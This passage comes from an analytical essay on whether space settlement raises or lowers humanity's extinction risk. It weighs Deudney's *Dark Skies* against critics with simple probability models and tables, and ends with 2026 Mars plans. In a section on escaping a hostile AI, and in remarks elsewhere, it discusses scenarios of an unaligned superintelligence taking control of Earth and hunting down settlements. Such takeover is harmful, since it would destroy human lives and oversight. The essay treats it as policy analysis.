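Settlers might evolve into new species over a very long time, or engineer themselves into new ones much sooner. Roy notes that a general agreement against such engineering might not be enough, because a single isolated settlement could break it. Deudney compares the replacement of humans with extinction, and he also thinks that a split into species would make extermination easier. Anyone who released a disease that killed all humans now would risk dying of it, but members of another species might be immune.

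McCluskey doesn't think this danger is new, and cites smallpox in the Americas, which killed Europeans and Native Americans at very different rates even though they belonged to one species. So the danger can arise without space settlement, although greater biological differences could make it worse. McCluskey thinks the outcome depends more on how fast people develop defences.

Globus argues that genetic engineering and machine enhancement will probably cause trouble on Earth well before large-scale settlement. A hostile group on Earth could also attack with little warning, while a fleet from the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, might take years to arrive. Halting settlement would remove some of the places where people could create a dangerous new species, but they are likely to try first on Earth.

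"Monster multiplication" is Deudney's name for dangers nobody can yet describe. More settlements would mean more groups trying out new technologies and new kinds of society, and any of them might produce something disastrous. Globus accepts this, but says the same was true when people began chipping flint into arrowheads. He adds that it would take a much bigger disaster to destroy every settlement than to destroy Earth alone.

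### Would a war kill every side?

Fenwick agrees that the conflicts Deudney describes are a real concern, but asks why they would kill everyone involved, since "the victors would still be around."

The victors might die too if they still depended on Earth. Roy expects settlements to need fresh plants, animals and microbes from Earth occasionally, so settlers who ruined the planet might slowly die out. But people who need supplies from Earth also have a strong reason not to attack it. Once a settlement is independent enough to be a serious rival, it may be independent enough to survive Earth's destruction. So a war would cause extinction only if the two sides destroyed each other, perhaps with weapons that continued toward their targets after the people who launched them were dead. This could happen, but it is much less likely than war.

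Fenwick's objection is weaker if the victors are no longer *Homo sapiens* and only that species counts as humanity, because humanity would then be extinct even if one side survived. How far Deudney's "catastrophic" falls short of the extinction he predicts may depend largely on this definition.

Fenwick makes the same objection to Deudney's explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Deudney suggests that civilizations either expanded into space and killed themselves or saw the danger and stayed at home. But if wars leave victors, the victors could keep expanding, and one such civilization might be enough to make the galaxy look inhabited. Staying at home would explain the lack of visible aliens only if every civilization did so for an extremely long time. That lack is weak evidence for Deudney's view because it fits many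 other explanations, including that intelligent life is very rare.

### Beyond the solar system

In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), Émile Torres extended the argument to other stars. The article popularized a paper in the journal *Futures* that drew on *Dark Skies* before the book was published. Torres expects that as people spread from planet to planet, they will become different species with their own languages, religions and governments. In extracts in Genetic Literacy Project's *Space colonization could be a really bad idea for humanity*, Torres says these species would find it increasingly hard to understand one another's motives, and would have redirected asteroids, lasers and weapons that nobody can yet imagine.

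Distance makes the problem of authority much worse. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so exchanging a question and an answer would take over eight years, and no government could intervene in a crisis in time. Bostrom had counted every second of delay in settling space as a loss, but Torres concludes that each one is "immensely desirable", in a passage quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

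The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres twice. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), he accepts that plans for space should take the risk of vast suffering seriously, but calls Torres's picture of perpetual conflict largely flawed. He worries more that belief in this picture will delay or prevent a flourishing future.

Ćirković's second reply, *The nutshell kings* (2022), is harsher. He dismisses Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons as "bad science-fiction nonsense" and sees no sign that anyone could build them with realistic amounts of energy and time. He mocks the idea that a writer in Philadelphia in 2018 could understand the problems of distant civilizations better than their own inhabitants. He also objects that the argument from suffering rests on negative utilitarianism, a minority view in ethics that gives priority to reducing suffering.

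The point about weapons counts against Torres's most extreme scenarios, though Ćirković accepts that smaller weapons could be used between planets or stars. His appeal to the good sense of future people is less convincing, because intelligent people may fight when attack is easier than defence, even though both sides would prefer peace. The argument about annihilation also does not depend on negative utilitarianism.

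More recent work puts less weight on war. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, looks for events that could destroy a civilization of any size. One candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Another is a self-replicating machine that hunts down inhabited planets. It would take only one star system to start such a disaster, deliberately or by accident. If each of N systems has a probability q of starting one in any century, the probability that it happens within t centuries is

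1 − (1 − q)^(Nt).

As N and t grow, this probability approaches 1 for any fixed q above zero. Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have found a form of government that could prevent it.

Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the post, doubts several of the dangers. He thinks an advanced civilization could find and destroy hostile machines before they became too powerful, and that targets could make small, unpredictable movements to keep distant attackers from aiming accurately. Stone had expected conflicts between star systems to favour the attacker, but now leans toward thinking they favour the defender. Vacuum decay is harder to dismiss because there is no known protection against it. However, physicists don't know whether it is possible, and Finnveden notes that even if it is, technology might be unable to trigger it.

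Ord, also commenting on Stone's post, considers this argument more robust than arguments about space wars. He illustrates it with deliberately arbitrary numbers. Suppose each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail, so local disasters end humanity only if they strike everywhere in the same century. With N planets, the risk per century is approximately

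0.1^N + N/1,000,000.

The first term shrinks as people settle more planets, and the second grows.

| Planets | Existential risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

The risk is lowest at six planets and returns to 10 per cent at about 105,000. (For numbers that large, Stone's formula replaces the simple sum.) On these figures, a few settlements around the Sun would make humanity much safer, while settling the galaxy would be disastrous unless people made each system far less dangerous. But in Ord's model, every planet has the same small chance of destroying the others, however many there are. Deudney thinks that chance would jump as soon as a second independent world existed, because Earth would then have a rival.

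## A future with settlements compared with a future on Earth

A second independent world might be a rival to Earth, but it would also be a refuge. Globus complains in *The Space Review* that *Dark Skies* never compares a future with settlements to one without them.

Globus compares the two futures, starting with five dangers that exist whether or not people settle space: asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and runaway technology. He argues that any of these could kill everyone if everyone lives on Earth. With independent settlements, humanity would survive most of these catastrophes, and the settlers could then repopulate Earth and restore the species they had kept alive or archived.

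Globus's comparison favours settlement partly because of the futures he picks. His settled future has an advanced society that can survive without Earth and rebuild it, while his Earth-bound future still has thousands of nuclear warheads. Deudney wants people to stay on an Earth that has almost none. A fair comparison would also include weak settlements that need supplies from Earth, and an Earth where disarmament has failed.

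### Risks that reach every world

Settlements are a good defence against dangers that strike one planet at a time. But Ord warns in *The Precipice* that many risks, such as disease, war and tyranny, are correlated, meaning that if they strike one world they are likely to strike the others too. He considers the risk from unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human interests, "almost completely correlated".

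A version of Ord's many-planet model, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose that each world's own, local risk is still 10 per cent per century, but that the shared risk of a disaster that kills everyone everywhere starts at 1 per cent. The risk of extinction with one world is

1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 10.9%.

With two self-supporting worlds, it falls to

1 − (1 − 0.10²) × 0.99 = 2.0%.

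Settlement would make extinction more likely here only if it raised the shared risk from 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent. In general, if the local risk is p and the shared risk is s, a second world makes extinction more likely only if it raises the shared risk above (p + s)/(1 + p).

Swapping the two risks leaves the danger on a single world unchanged but removes most of the benefit of a second.

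| | Mostly local risk | Mostly shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Local risk on each world | 10% | 1% |
| Shared risk | 1% | 10% |
| Extinction risk with one world | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Extinction risk with two worlds | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Shared risk above which settlement does net harm | 10% | 10.9% |

In the right-hand column, a war between worlds that added one percentage point to the shared risk would be enough to prove Deudney right.

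Ord's own estimates look more like the right-hand column. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at about one in ten. If unaligned AI would reach every settled world, settlements could not reduce that part of the risk, which is about three-fifths of the total.

The split between local and shared risk is a guess, and so is how much risk rivalry would add. It is unclear when a settlement could survive without Earth, and until then it would offer little protection.

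Some dangers don't clearly belong in either row. An engineered germ that escaped from a laboratory by accident might never reach Mars, because the journey takes months and a sick crew would probably show symptoms on the way. But someone who wanted to kill everybody could send one there on purpose.

### Could settlers escape a hostile AI?

Ord's claim about AI is open to dispute. Globus thinks that thousands or millions of kilometres of vacuum might hinder even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The philosopher David Thorstad finds such an escape hard to imagine, and asks in *High risk, low reward* whether a machine that controlled all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

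Matthew Rendall offers a more detailed defence in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. An AI that spreads as information needs somebody to receive it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and many of these would refuse contact with other worlds. Some might protect themselves with a superintelligence of their own. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to hold out.

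Readers of Rendall's post replied that a hostile AI could send a probe, which is far easier than sending a colony. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so nowhere in the solar system is very remote. Another reader noted that people on other worlds would probably need technology at least as good as today's to stay alive. A Stone Age refuge therefore couldn't work anywhere that people need machines to breathe.

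Rendall answers that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that the hermits might see the probe coming. But if the AI had killed everyone on Earth to use the planet's resources, it would have the same reason to take the hermits' resources. Having many settlements may also help less than it seems, because a single AI would be hunting all of them, and a method that found one would probably find the rest. If ten settlements each had a 10 per cent chance of escaping, at least one would escape 65 per cent of the time if their chances were independent, and less often if they tended to be found together.

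Deudney thinks settling space would increase the danger from AI. According to Fenwick, he argues that people on Earth could not stop a distant settlement from building an unfriendly AI. Rendall's argument adds to this worry, because a settlement that can keep out signals and ships can also keep out inspectors.

Globus sees isolation as a safety measure and would put dangerous research in remote habitats, which others could destroy if an experiment got out of control. This might work for a germ, but it would work less well for an AI that could copy itself elsewhere by radio before anyone noticed a problem.

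### Settlement and the time of perils

Whether settlement makes humanity safer also affects how much it is worth doing to prevent extinction this century. Thorstad begins with a model due to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and almost a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

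Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks alone. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which covers this century and all those that can be expected to follow. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, however high or low that risk is. Humanity would face the same danger in every later century and would probably not last long enough to enjoy Bostrom's vast future.

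Reducing risk is worth more if civilization grows, but perhaps not enough more. Thorstad considers settlers who spread through space in every direction, so each century's value grows with the cube of time. If risk stays at 20 per cent per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth about 60 times the value of the present century. He cautions that the expansion would have to begin soon and continue for a very long time.

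Reducing existential risk now has astronomical value only if the risk falls later. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The table gives Thorstad's values for removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming that risk is 20 per cent per century during the perilous period and that value does not grow.

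| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The longtermist claim that reducing risk today has astronomical value requires the time of perils to be short and the risk afterward to be tiny. Space settlement is one proposed way to achieve this. Even Sagan, whose caution about settling other worlds Deudney shares, wrote that every civilization must become spacefaring to survive. If Deudney is right that settlement raises the total risk, longtermists lose this way of ending the time of perils, and their claim loses one of its supports.

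Thorstad also rejects the claim that settling space would end the perilous period, but his argument doesn't rely on Deudney's claims about war. He accepts that settlements would protect humanity well against natural disasters, but Ord puts all natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. Ord's total is so high mostly because of dangers from people and their machines. The distances between stars might give settlers years to prepare for those dangers, but humanity will take millennia to settle around many stars, far too late to make the perilous period short.

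Rendall is more hopeful about settlements near the Sun. Deudney has compared a settled solar system to the Polynesian islands armed with hydrogen bombs, but Rendall, like Sandberg, expects distance to help the defenders. South American states have fought few wars with each other, perhaps because barriers such as the Amazon limit contact between neighbours, leaving them little to fight about. Distance might keep settlements at peace in the same way.

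Rendall claims only that settling space could lead to a very long future, not that people should do it, and grants that the attempt could create worse dangers or spread the suffering of wild animals to other planets. For someone who maximizes expected value, that claim may be enough to answer Thorstad, because even a small chance of an almost riskless future can outweigh everything else in the calculation. But the same reasoning applies to a small chance that settlement would cause extinction, so it doesn't answer Deudney.

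Longtermists can also argue that the period of high risk might end because people become wiser or because rich societies spend much more on safety. Thorstad examines both possibilities and finds the evidence for them too weak. He sets aside the possibility that an AI could take control of civilization and manage its risks, because assessing it would need a separate paper. Rendall considers this omission a large gap in the argument.

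### What staying on Earth would require

Deudney's plan also depends on an end to the time of perils. If Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving a 500-year halt, so the halt makes sense only if people use the time to make the Earth much safer.

Political unity is the obvious way to do this, but Thorstad doubts it would be enough. A government with 5 per cent of the world's people would represent twenty times as many people if it governed everyone. He infers that it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk, which is far less than longtermists need. His estimate leaves out an important benefit of a single government, which could end arms races between states and so make people safer even if nobody cared more about humanity than before.

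Fenwick thinks Deudney neglects the coercion that may be necessary to keep humanity on Earth. Some people will always want to leave, and somebody would have to stop them. Deudney warns that expansionists have such grand aims that they may feel entitled to use any means. Fenwick replies that people could excuse extreme oppression in the same way if their aim were to prevent extinction.

The force needed to enforce a ban on settling Mars would depend on how many people could build large rockets. Few can at present, and a launch is very hard to hide, so the ban would be easier to police than one on engineering germs. But spaceflight is getting cheaper. Wismayer (2026), in *The Mars Delusion*, puts the cost of launching a kilogram at about $54,000 in the early shuttle era and around $1,500 with SpaceX's rockets. A ban that lasted for centuries would probably have to restrain many more people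 than it would today.

A world government could enforce the ban, but accounts of Deudney's view of such a government differ. Milligan says Deudney rejects it as authoritarian. Crawford points out that Deudney has recommended it elsewhere, provided it is federal and has strong checks on its power. Both can be right if Deudney mainly fears a world government that has enemies in space. But a government that stopped people from leaving Earth for centuries could also have many enemies on Earth.

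Crawford's proposed federation of Earth and its settlements would be of this kind. He thinks it is feasible because he expects world government and settlement to develop over roughly the same century. He suggests starting with stronger United Nations oversight of space, perhaps through a new UN space agency. He cites Hawaii, a US state in the middle of the Pacific, to show that a federation can span great distances. Hawaii is weak evidence that distant settlements would join willingly, because the United States annexed it.

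Crawford admits that all this sounds utopian, because humanity lacks the sense of community that a world government would need. Deudney himself thinks pictures of the whole Earth help create that sense. Crawford takes this as a sign that space activity could help produce the politics that would make settlement safe.

Milligan makes the most practical objection to relinquishment, which is that it has no political route. He wishes that people had given up nuclear weapons before they became normal, but can't see how they could have done it. He argues that even a danger ten times greater would not make up for the lack of a route. Deudney answers on page 381 that nothing as difficult and dangerous as settling space can realistically be called inevitable. He has a point, because it is easier to forgo settlements that nobody has built and that may never work than to surrender working weapons that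 governments already have.

Milligan also questions whether the danger would last. Since defenders could use the same asteroid technology as attackers, he thinks there may be a "bottleneck of risk" that humanity has to get through once. He compares it with the Cold War, when the worst danger fell within a fairly short period.

If he is right, and settlements would make humanity safe afterwards, delay is useful only if it makes the bottleneck less dangerous. If each century on Earth carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction, for example, waiting a century would have to cut the danger of the bottleneck by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. Better treaties might achieve that, but waiting without them would only add risk.

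### Mars as a refuge in 2026

Relinquishment has powerful opponents. In his inaugural address in January 2025, President Donald Trump promised to send American astronauts to plant the flag on Mars. In May 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced plans to sell shares to the public. "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," it told investors. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wants the money partly to put people on the Moon and Mars, citing threats that could wipe out civilization.

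Musk could also receive new shares worth $600 billion or more. According to another Fortune report (2026), he gets them only if the company is worth $7.5 trillion and at least a million people live permanently on Mars. A state that adopted Deudney's policy would have to forbid its most valuable space company from pursuing the company's stated purpose.

Musk includes AI among the dangers. In a December 2026 interview with *Tablet* magazine, he proposed storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space (InternetUA, *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі*, 2026). He fears a new dark age in which people forget how to maintain their technology. *Elon Musk imagine une stratégie pour préserver le savoir de l’humanité* (Amoussou, 2026) presents the archive as a response to world war, a major catastrophe or an AI that escapes control.

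An archive on Mars might help survivors recover from a collapse, but it can't prevent extinction. Survivors who had forgotten how to build rockets could not fetch it, so it would have to send its contents by radio to someone who still had a receiver. InternetUA notes that Musk has not explained how later generations would access it.

A Martian city would be a better refuge, though perhaps not from AI. Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into SpaceX three months before the filing, and he is developing a network of satellites for AI called Starmind. In Rendall's argument, the settlers who survive are those who cut themselves off. A city supplied by a company that runs AI across the solar system would struggle to do that.

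Other critics doubt that the city could exist. The Nerd Reich's *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy* features the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who treats settling Mars as a delusion. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* points out that nobody has tested whether humans can reproduce and thrive on another planet. If they can't, a settlement could not replace its population, so it could not become a lasting refuge or the independent rival that Deudney fears. These critics agree with Deudney that people shouldn't count on Mars, but their reasons make the main danger he warns about less likely.

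The philosopher Ben Bramble comes closer to Deudney's position in the book *Lunacy* (2026). Bramble rejects the idea of "backing up" humanity and wants new space activity in the short to medium term to be purely scientific and run jointly by governments. Unlike Deudney, he would also postpone asteroid deflection until civilization has matured. In a review also titled *Lunacy*, Foust (2026) writes that this programme is as unrealistic as a million-person city on Mars within 25 years.

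Fast progress in AI makes both timetables doubtful. In 2024 Musk predicted a city on Mars in perhaps 20 years and certainly in 30. If an AI able to kill everyone arrives within ten years, there will be no self-supporting city to flee to, and a ban on building one will make no difference. Fenwick noted in 2022 that *Dark Skies* leaves out how AI would change the course of settlement, and that readers who expect advanced AI soon may find the book less relevant.

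If people keep control of AI, it could speed up engineering that Deudney expected to take centuries. His argument depends on politics improving before settlement becomes easy, so faster engineering makes his warning more urgent. The exception is if AI also speeds up political progress, for instance by helping inspectors verify that states are keeping their treaties. Robots might also build mines and factories on other worlds long before people could live there. A ban on human settlements wouldn't cover these robots, but Deudney's separate rule against any state or company moving asteroids on its own would.
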